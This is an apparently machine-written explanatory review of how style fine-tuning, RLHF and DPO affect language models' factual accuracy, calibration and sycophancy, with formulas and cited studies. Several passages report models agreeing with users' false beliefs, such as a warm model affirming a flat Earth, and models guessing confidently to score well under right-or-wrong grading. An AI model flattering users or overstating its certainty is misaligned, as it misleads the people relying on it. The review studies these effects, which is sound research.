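# Side effects of style-oriented fine-tuning on factual reliability and calibrated confidence in language models

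## Style training, factual reliability and calibrated confidence

Style-oriented fine-tuning is further training that aims to change an already trained language model's style without changing its factual knowledge. Companies that build chatbots from these models want them to sound fluent, confident, warm and human. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) give several examples in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", Anthropic wants its models to maintain a "warm relationship" with users, and the companion services Replika and Character.ai design theirs for friendship and romance.

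Researchers have begun to ask what style training changes besides style. The model might give more wrong answers. It might be right as often as before but sound more confident, or people might believe it more readily. These are different harms, and a test for one can miss the others.

### From base model to assistant

Every chatbot starts as a base model, which developers train on a very large body of text only to predict the next token. A base model may respond to a question with three more questions, because many pages that contain one question go on to list others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, says, "A base model does not answer you." Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

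Style training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to assign a higher probability to each token of those responses. Each token counts equally, whether it conveys tone or a date, so a dataset written to teach a style also teaches whatever else it contains.

Preference optimisation comes next. Here raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which response raters would prefer. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard formula. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$,

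$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a predicted 50–50 split among raters, and a lead of two points means about 88% for the higher-scoring response. The developers then train the assistant to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

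The second term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. Neither formula has a variable for whether $y$ is true, so truth affects training only through the raters' choices. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns that preference too.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but adjusts the assistant on them directly, with no separate reward model.

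The sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning became standard with InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of much larger base models. The textbook also notes that companies rarely run the sequence just once; they keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Newer recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on such tasks. Its developers also chose the DPO data to encourage concise responses, so some of the style training happens within ordinary post-training rather than as a separate step.

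### What it means to change only the style

Suppose someone asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A neutral answer might be, "No. The wall is only a few metres wide, and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away." A warm answer might be, "Oh, I love this question, and you're in good company for wondering! Sadly it isn't. The wall is only a few metres wide, and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away." An assertive answer might be, "Absolutely not. The wall is a few metres wide and the Moon is 384,000 kilometres away. There is no question about it."

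In warmth fine-tuning, developers use supervised fine-tuning to train a model on thousands of responses rewritten to sound warm. Ibrahim and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses, with explicit instructions to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy of each original.

The assertive answer is harder to treat as a purely stylistic change than the warm one. "There is no question about it" is a claim about how certain the matter is. That claim is justified here, but adding the same phrase to a disputed date in archaeology would mislead readers, even though the date itself stayed the same. Assertiveness involves both style and substance, so confidence needs its own measurements.

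Companies tell their customers that the separation holds. According to an OpenAI help page, choosing a personality for ChatGPT "only guides how ChatGPT communicates" and does not change what the system can do. A companion page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, describes a warmth setting that keeps "the same capabilities" and adjusts "the vibe". The personality page shows seven voices answering whether ants farm fungi. All seven answer yes, but they differ in what else they assert. The "Quirky" version adds that ants were already farming fungi when dinosaurs were alive, a checkable claim that the "Efficient" version does not make.

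Ibrahim and colleagues write that such settings assume developers can alter a model's conversational style without compromising its core properties. *LIMA* (2023) proposed an earlier version of this idea, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training only teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, about a thousand well-chosen examples should be enough to make an assistant, and the researchers collected that many.

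Later experiments supported part of this, but they also showed that post-training can change more than style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), a hundred examples were enough to fix most errors of style and format, but reasoning kept improving with more data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the shallow part of what post-training adds and gave only that part to a base model. That model still did worse than the fully trained assistant, particularly on mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

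The assumption also does not follow from the hypothesis. Suppose style training only selects one manner of speaking from the many in the pretraining text. If people who write warmly also soften hard truths more often, selecting their manner would also select that habit, and the model could become less accurate without losing any facts.

Some developers have never seen a model's persona as only a matter of style. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a model's traits have "wide-ranging effects" on how it acts. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues write that the assistant's persona shapes apparent values and beliefs as well as surface behaviour.

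### Being right and being calibrated

Factual reliability is how often a model's answers are correct, including when the user is upset or has just stated a false belief. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Style training can worsen a model's calibration without changing its accuracy. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 65% confidence. It gets 54 of the first group and 26 of the second right, so it is perfectly calibrated and has 80 correct answers. Its developer then trains it to sound decisive, and it gives the same 100 answers with 95% confidence in each. An accuracy test would show no change. But a user who double-checks answers below 80% confidence would have caught 14 of the 20 errors before the training and would catch none after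 it.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports cover dozens of benchmarks, but none includes a calibration figure. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include one. Outsiders therefore have to measure the effect of style training on calibration themselves.

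The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 72 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 57 right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.18 and 0.03. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.105, an average gap of 10.5 percentage points.

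The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat p_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The two can disagree, though, as the same 200 answers show under three different ways of assigning confidence:

| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
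|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.105 | 0.240 |
| 64.5% for every answer | 0 | 0.229 |
| 72% and 57% | 0 | 0.223 |

The model in the middle row has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad because it reports its overall success rate every time. The Brier score penalises this, although it also mixes calibration with how hard the questions are, so changes in it are harder to interpret. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that ECE also depends on where the researcher draws the bins. Many studies add AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC measures only ranking, so it stays the same when a model inflates all its confidence by the same amount, even though the model is no longer calibrated.

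### Where the confidence comes from

All these measures need a confidence figure, and researchers have several ways of getting one.

Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to the answer token it chooses. It works well for multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer. It works less well for open questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sample many answers to the same question and group them by meaning. If seven out of ten samples name Paris, in any wording, the semantic confidence in Paris is 70%. Verbalised confidence is the confidence the model states when asked, in words or as a percentage.

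Chatbot users normally see none of these, only prose. The main form of certainty available to them is what Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, call linguistic assertiveness, the degree of certainty conveyed by wording such as "it is certain that" or "there is a possibility that". In their tests, human ratings of how assertive a text sounded only weakly tracked the model's internal certainty.

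Models' stated confidence is also only weakly related to their internal confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 models. The correlation across questions averaged 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Whether a model's token probabilities or its stated confidence is better calibrated can depend on how the token probabilities are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answers and stated confidence fixed and varied only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. This change alone reversed which kind of confidence had the lower ECE in eight of 20 comparisons, which covered five models and four sets of questions. A finding that some training "made the model overconfident" is therefore incomplete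 without the kind of confidence measured and the method used to measure it. Style training could plausibly leave token probabilities unchanged while greatly changing the wording, which is what users see.

### Sycophancy and trust calibration

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits a popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who described a tendency to match the user's beliefs over the truth. Ibrahim and colleagues use the usual test. They add "I think the answer is London" to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" and measure how much more often the model gets it wrong.

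Sycophancy has to be defined separately from warmth, or the claim that warmth causes sycophancy becomes true by definition. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions: the user signals a belief or a self-image, the response shifts towards it, and the shift compromises evidence, correction or honest doubt. Warmth, politeness and sincere agreement do not qualify on their own. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model expresses sympathy and then agrees that the Earth is flat. Under the three conditions, only the agreement is sycophantic. The conditions also cover a response that says nothing false but leaves the user's error uncorrected, which a test scored only on false statements would miss.

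Trust calibration is how closely a user's acceptance of answers matches whether the answers are right. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea to research on operators of industrial automation, who had to decide when to rely on the machine. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

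The overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of how often users accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. For example, two users might each accept 80 of 100 answers from a model that is right 80 times. One might accept exactly the correct answers, while the other accepts answers at random and so, on average, accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 16 correct ones.

Experience alone does not reliably teach users to discount an unreliable chatbot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot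 persuaded people 48% of the time, and the always-right one 38%. The study did not vary the chatbot's tone, but it suggests that users would mostly need to be shown the correct answers to learn to discount a system that sounds surer than it should.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can show whether a training objective rewards or punishes miscalibration, but the result applies to a real model only if the model comes close enough to the assumptions of the proof. Comparisons of released models, by contrast, cover systems that people use. For instance, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, find that post-trained models are more accurate than their base versions but worse calibrated. But the two versions differ in data, objective and much else, so such a comparison cannot show that style training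 caused the worse calibration.

Controlled training experiments can show whether style training makes models less reliable if they have the right control, but the sharpest dispute in the field is over what that control should be. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warm made more errors, while models trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style stayed reliable. They concluded that warmth was responsible. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained models on the original responses without rewriting them, and reliability still fell. They attributed the decline to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the test tasks.

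If tests show that a developer can restore accuracy or calibration while keeping the warm or confident voice, the loss came from the training method rather than the voice. Knowledge editing targets substance instead of style. It tries to change what a trained model says about one chosen fact, without retraining the model or altering anything else, and its side effects indicate how separable the model's abilities are.

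Only experiments with people can show whether style affects how much people trust a model, and most of these experiments briefly expose participants to a system they don't know. Reports about deployed chatbots, such as those about OpenAI's reversal of a ChatGPT personality update over sycophancy, cover real users over longer periods, but they have no comparison group, and companies usually publish little about what they changed in training.

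## Theory of why some training keeps confidence calibrated and some does not

Base models learn from text without confidence scores, so nobody trains them to judge how likely they are to be right. Yet Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' semantic confidence closely matched their accuracy as long as the models answered without reasoning first. The researchers' explanation for this also suggests which kinds of later training should preserve calibration and which might break it.

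### Calibration as a by-product of predicting text

Pretraining lowers the cross-entropy loss. For a single training text, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

The argument uses semantic confidence, the probability a model assigns to the meaning of its answer. A function $B_x$ sorts the possible answers to a question $x$ into classes by meaning, and summing the probabilities of the strings in each class gives a distribution $\pi_x$ over meanings. The most probable class, $k^*$, counts as the model's answer, and $\pi_x(k^*)$ is its semantic confidence.

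Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on a large set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It can easily lower its loss if, whenever its confidence is 70%, it multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by 6/7 and the probability of every other string by 4/3, so that the split becomes 60/40. The loss rises by 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the top answer is right and falls by 0.288 on the other 40%. The average change is 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023, so the model predicts the data better without learning any new facts. An underconfident model could lower its loss in the same way by moving in the other direction. Only a calibrated model cannot improve this way, so if training has already made every improvement of this kind, the model must be calibrated.

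The equivalence theorem makes this exact. Let $p_x(z)$ be the probability that the model gives to the string $z$, and let $\tau$ be any rule that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. The rule produces an adjusted model:

$$p_x^{\tau}(z) \propto p_x(z)\,\exp\!\big(\tau(\pi_x(k^*))\cdot \mathbf{1}\{B_x(z)=k^*\}\big)$$

A positive $\tau$ raises the probability of the top class at that level of confidence, and a negative one lowers it. For any model, any grouping and any distribution of questions $x$ with reference answers $y$, the theorem says that

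$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{B_x(y)=k^*\}-\pi_x(k^*)\,\big|\,\pi_x(k^*)\big]=0 \iff \mathbb{E}[-\log p_x(y)]\le \mathbb{E}[-\log p_x^{\tau}(y)]\ \text{ for every } \tau$$

A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment $\tau$ of its top answer, based only on its confidence, would lower its loss. The proof uses the slope of the loss as the adjustment begins, which is the average of $\tau$ times the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the model is calibrated, this slope is zero for every $\tau$, and because the loss curves upwards, no adjustment can lower it. If the model is miscalibrated, the slope is downward for some $\tau$, so a small adjustment of that kind lowers the loss.

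### Which steps are proved

The theorem is proved, but it does not show that real models reach this state. Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps to show that, and both are partly conjecture.

One assumption is that pretraining makes every improvement the model could easily learn. This draws on work by Błasiok and colleagues, who proved a related but weaker result about neural networks. The assumption is fairly modest, since it does not require the model to be the best possible predictor.

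The other is that the adjustment is easy to learn. This is not obvious, because a model writes one token at a time. To make the answer "Paris" less likely across all its wordings, it has to change the probabilities of its first token. The researchers proved that a small circuit can make the right changes if it is given, at each point in the answer, the probability that the model will end up in its top class. The adjustment is therefore easy to represent under that condition, but they have not proved that training would find it.

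The theory requires that a model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing, though it need not be able to identify the correct one. This is plausible for the capital of France but much less plausible for a long mathematics problem, where the model has no answer until it has worked through the steps. The theory therefore has a testable consequence, because it gives no reason to expect calibration on such problems.

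Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same kind of slope argument to reach a weaker conclusion about calibration at a single probability threshold. They also show why a calibrated base model can still be unreliable. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the base model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors. But it would not be calibrated in their sense, because its outputs would not follow the distribution of the training text.

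### Why the argument covers SFT but not RLHF or DPO

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the same argument applies, but it implies calibration only on the fine-tuning data. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their theory strictly applies only when the training and test questions come from the same distribution. They argue that pretraining data are so broad that a base model behaves as if it had trained on the test questions too. That argument is much weaker for a few thousand friendly conversations, and the theory does not strictly cover a model that is fine-tuned on them and then tested on trivia. Shi and colleagues blame this kind of mismatch for the decline in reliability after empathy training.

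In the theorem, an answer counts as right if it matches the reference answer in the data. If the warm responses in a style-training dataset go along with users' mistakes, minimising the loss calibrates the model to agreement with the user rather than to truth.

The argument also holds only if the loss is low on text the model has not seen. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, image classifiers are often overconfident because practitioners keep training them after the loss on unseen images has begun to rise. Many passes over a small style dataset could make a language model overconfident in the same way. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which calibration did worsen over post-training that included SFT as well as RLHF.

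RLHF replaces the cross-entropy loss with a score for the response, and a model that is 70% confident and 60% right does not generally raise that score by becoming less confident. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO's loss is also a cross-entropy, but one that measures how well the model predicts which of two responses the raters preferred. A model that minimises this loss well should be calibrated about raters' choices, but it may not be calibrated about whether its answers are correct.

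The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO, but it does not rule it out. It covers only confidence measured by repeated sampling, so it makes no prediction about the stated confidence percentages or tone of a model's answers.

### What reward training aims for

To find out which way confidence moves under reward training, one has to work out which distribution the training aims for. For a single prompt, the objective from the previous section is

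$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the new probability of response $y$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ the old one. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

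$$R(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ and collecting everything that does not depend on $y$ into one constant gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a second proof, which shows that this optimum, $\pi^*$, is unique. The objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, and that divergence is zero only when the two are identical. Physicists know the formula for $\pi^*$ as the Boltzmann distribution. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by solving this formula for the reward, so DPO targets the same optimum by a different method.

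The formula is easiest to use as a ratio between two responses, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, do:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Small differences in reward can have huge effects. If two responses start out equally likely and $\beta$ = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward that is 0.1 higher makes one response more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

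### Two worked cases

Both cases are invented and use $\beta$ = 0.1. In the first, a model splits 70/30 between two answers on a large set of questions, and the favoured answer is right on 70% of them. The model is perfectly calibrated. A grader then gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nothing in the questions lets the model tell which ones it has wrong, so the favoured answer earns 0.7 on average and the other earns 0.3. The new ratio is

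$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1}\approx 2.33\times 54.6\approx 127$$

or about 99/1. The favoured answer is still right on 70% of the questions, so the calibration error on this set goes from zero to 29 percentage points. The grader was honest and rewarded nothing except being right. In one respect the training even worked. A single sampled answer used to be right 58% of the time, because the model gave the less likely answer in 30% of samples, and now it is right almost 70% of the time.

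The confidences stay in the same order. By the same calculation, a 60/40 split becomes 92/8 and a 55/45 split becomes 77/23. The model is still most confident where it was before, so AUROC would not change, and a developer could in principle convert the inflated numbers back.

In the second case, training changes only the wording. A model answers "It may be Canberra" half the time and "It is definitely Canberra" the other half. If raters' taste adds 0.3 to the reward for the assertive version, the ratio of assertive to hedged answers becomes $e^{0.3/0.1}$, or about 20, so the model gives the assertive version about 95% of the time. Accuracy and semantic confidence stay the same, because both sentences count as the same answer. A test based on sampling would therefore find nothing wrong, even though users would hear certainty far more often. Such a bonus is realistic, since Sanz-Guerrero and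 colleagues cite evidence that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

The value of $\beta$ decides how large both effects are:

| $\beta$ | Confidence in an answer that is right 70% of the time (70% before training) | Share of assertive wording (50% before training) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 95% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

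In the second case, wording could change independently of substance only because there was just one answer. The earlier 70/30 model might hedge more on answers it finds unlikely, wording its favoured answer assertively 60% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time. The same bonus of 0.3 for assertive wording, with no reward for being right, would then raise the probability of the favoured answer from 70% to 86%. Rewarding tone alone would therefore make the model overconfident in the semantic sense too.

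### How far the formula can be trusted

Under the formula, whether reward training causes overconfidence depends on what the reward measures. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the old model is the prior and the exponentiated reward is the evidence. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the reward is positive for outputs that the old model underweights and negative for those it overweights, and training recovers the true distribution exactly. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10% when 70% and 30% would be right, a reward 0.135 lower for the favoured answer would correct it at $\beta$ = 0.1. But setting that reward requires knowing how overconfident the model is, and neither raters who pick the better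 response nor programs that check final answers supply that information.

It is also uncertain how close real training comes to the optimum. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. Training can also concentrate probability more than the formula predicts. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training tends to settle on a few high-scoring outputs if the model cannot represent the ideal distribution and $\beta$ is small. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the overconfidence of preference-trained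 models to a similar concentration, which it calls preference collapse.

Short training can also stop well before the optimum. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), two passes of training that rewarded sycophancy raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of an eight-billion-parameter model by only 0.006, too little to distinguish from chance. The worked cases therefore show the direction in which training pushes calibration much more reliably than the size of the change.

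### Right-or-wrong grading and guessing

So far the model has always given some answer. Kalai and colleagues ask why it answers even when it doesn't know. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

One explanation for why models guess instead of admitting ignorance is the way developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better however small $p$ is. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits ignorance on those 40 and about 70 if it guesses, but guessing also adds about 30 false statements.

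A penalty for errors changes this. If each wrong answer costs $c$ points, the expected score of a guess is $p-(1-p)c$, which is positive only when $p>c/(1+c)$. Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold instead. To make abstaining pay whenever confidence is below $t$, set the penalty at

$$c=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. With a penalty of 1 point, the guesser's score in the example falls to 40, while the honest model's stays at 60. The researchers want mainstream tests to state the threshold in each question, so that a model can adapt to it and an auditor can check whether it does. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at most.

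The arithmetic is indisputable, but its relevance depends on how grades affect training. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the grade is the reward, so it affects training directly. For other training, the argument assumes that developers choose data and methods that raise their test scores. This is likely, given how prominently they publish those scores, but it is a claim about companies that no theorem supports.

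The proposed remedy also needs models that can act on their own confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B does so imperfectly. Without a stated threshold, it tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When the researchers told it a threshold, it gave its own confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

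The argument has fewer implications for style than it may seem to. If the grader checks only the date, "I'm not sure, but perhaps 7 March" earns the same mark as "7 March". A vaguer answer such as "sometime in autumn" loses the point, so the grading discourages imprecision, but tone doesn't affect the mark. Kalai and colleagues analyze only the decision about what to say. They think a single dedicated test could fix a verbal habit such as opening with "Certainly", because the habit hardly affects other scores.

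GX-Chen and colleagues note that when two responses earn equal rewards, training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. If the reward depends only on correctness, the hedged and unhedged versions of a guess earn the same reward. A model that hedged half of its guesses before training, regardless of the guess, would therefore still hedge half of them, but it would make more guesses.

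## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training.

Outside researchers could not repeat the comparison on GPT-4 because OpenAI did not publish the base model. They turned to open-weight models, whose developers often release both the base and post-trained versions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama 2 70B with its chat version and found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of its token probabilities too.

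### Sampled answers to open questions

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory on a much larger scale, in more than 650 evaluations. They used base and post-trained models, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics). The models had to give a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, their reasoning followed by an answer.

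For each question, the researchers showed the model five examples and sampled 50 responses. Another language model reduced full-sentence responses to their core answers and, for the factual questions, grouped answers with the same meaning. The researchers calculated semantic confidence from these samples and measured its calibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE), which does not depend on where bins begin and end.

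Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, whether in a phrase or a sentence, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

To see which stage of post-training caused miscalibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with two versions of it, one trained with SFT alone and one with SFT followed by DPO. In line with their theory, the SFT version stayed fairly well calibrated, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated.

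This is only one lineage, and its DPO stage changed the data as well as the objective. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) controls for the data by training Qwen3-4B on identical data with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. SFT again produced well-calibrated confidence, and the other two methods made calibration worse. In the DPO pairs, the preferred response was the correct label from the SFT data, and the rejected one was a random wrong label or, for trivia and word problems, an empty string. The training did not reward a confident or friendly tone, so DPO can apparently damage calibration without any preference about style.

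*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), however, reports that SFT alone miscalibrated models on a multilingual version of MMLU, and suggests that a mismatch between the training data and the test caused this. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues allows for such a failure.

*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found a contrary result in models that take images as well as text. Fine-tuning raised both accuracy and average confidence in the LLaVA and Qwen-VL models, and calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. A model does not become overconfident if its accuracy rises as much as its confidence.

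### The separate effect of chain-of-thought

Chain-of-thought reasoning also worsened calibration, even in base models, which were underconfident on the two mathematics datasets when they reasoned before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how they measure confidence. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The semantic confidence is 60%, but if the most common answer is right on nearly every such question, accuracy is close to 100%.

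Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Base models were calibrated on the same datasets when they had to answer immediately, so the difficulty of mathematics does not by itself explain the miscalibration.

The researchers' theory attributes poor calibration to a model's inability to predict its final answer before working through the problem. To test this on five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to each model to produce, straight from the question, the range of final answers the model would normally give. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on was accurate, but calibration was poor where it was not, mainly with chain-of-thought.

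A comparison between a base model that answers at once and an assistant that reasons first would therefore mix two effects.

### Six pairs of models, with and without the chat format

Nakkiran and colleagues gave base models plain text, but gave post-trained models the same examples in a chat format with extra instructions. The difference in prompts might therefore also explain some of the miscalibration.

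Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, the set of markers that distinguish the user's messages from the assistant's. They tested the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on four-option MMLU questions. The post-trained models answered once in plain text, as the base models did, and once with the chat template. Confidence was the token probability of the answer letter.

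| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained in plain text | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
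| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated after post-training. For example, Qwen3 4B's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 73.0%, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

On average, post-training itself raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13, and the chat template raised it by another 0.03. The template therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the total increase, although it accounts for about half in the smaller Llama model.

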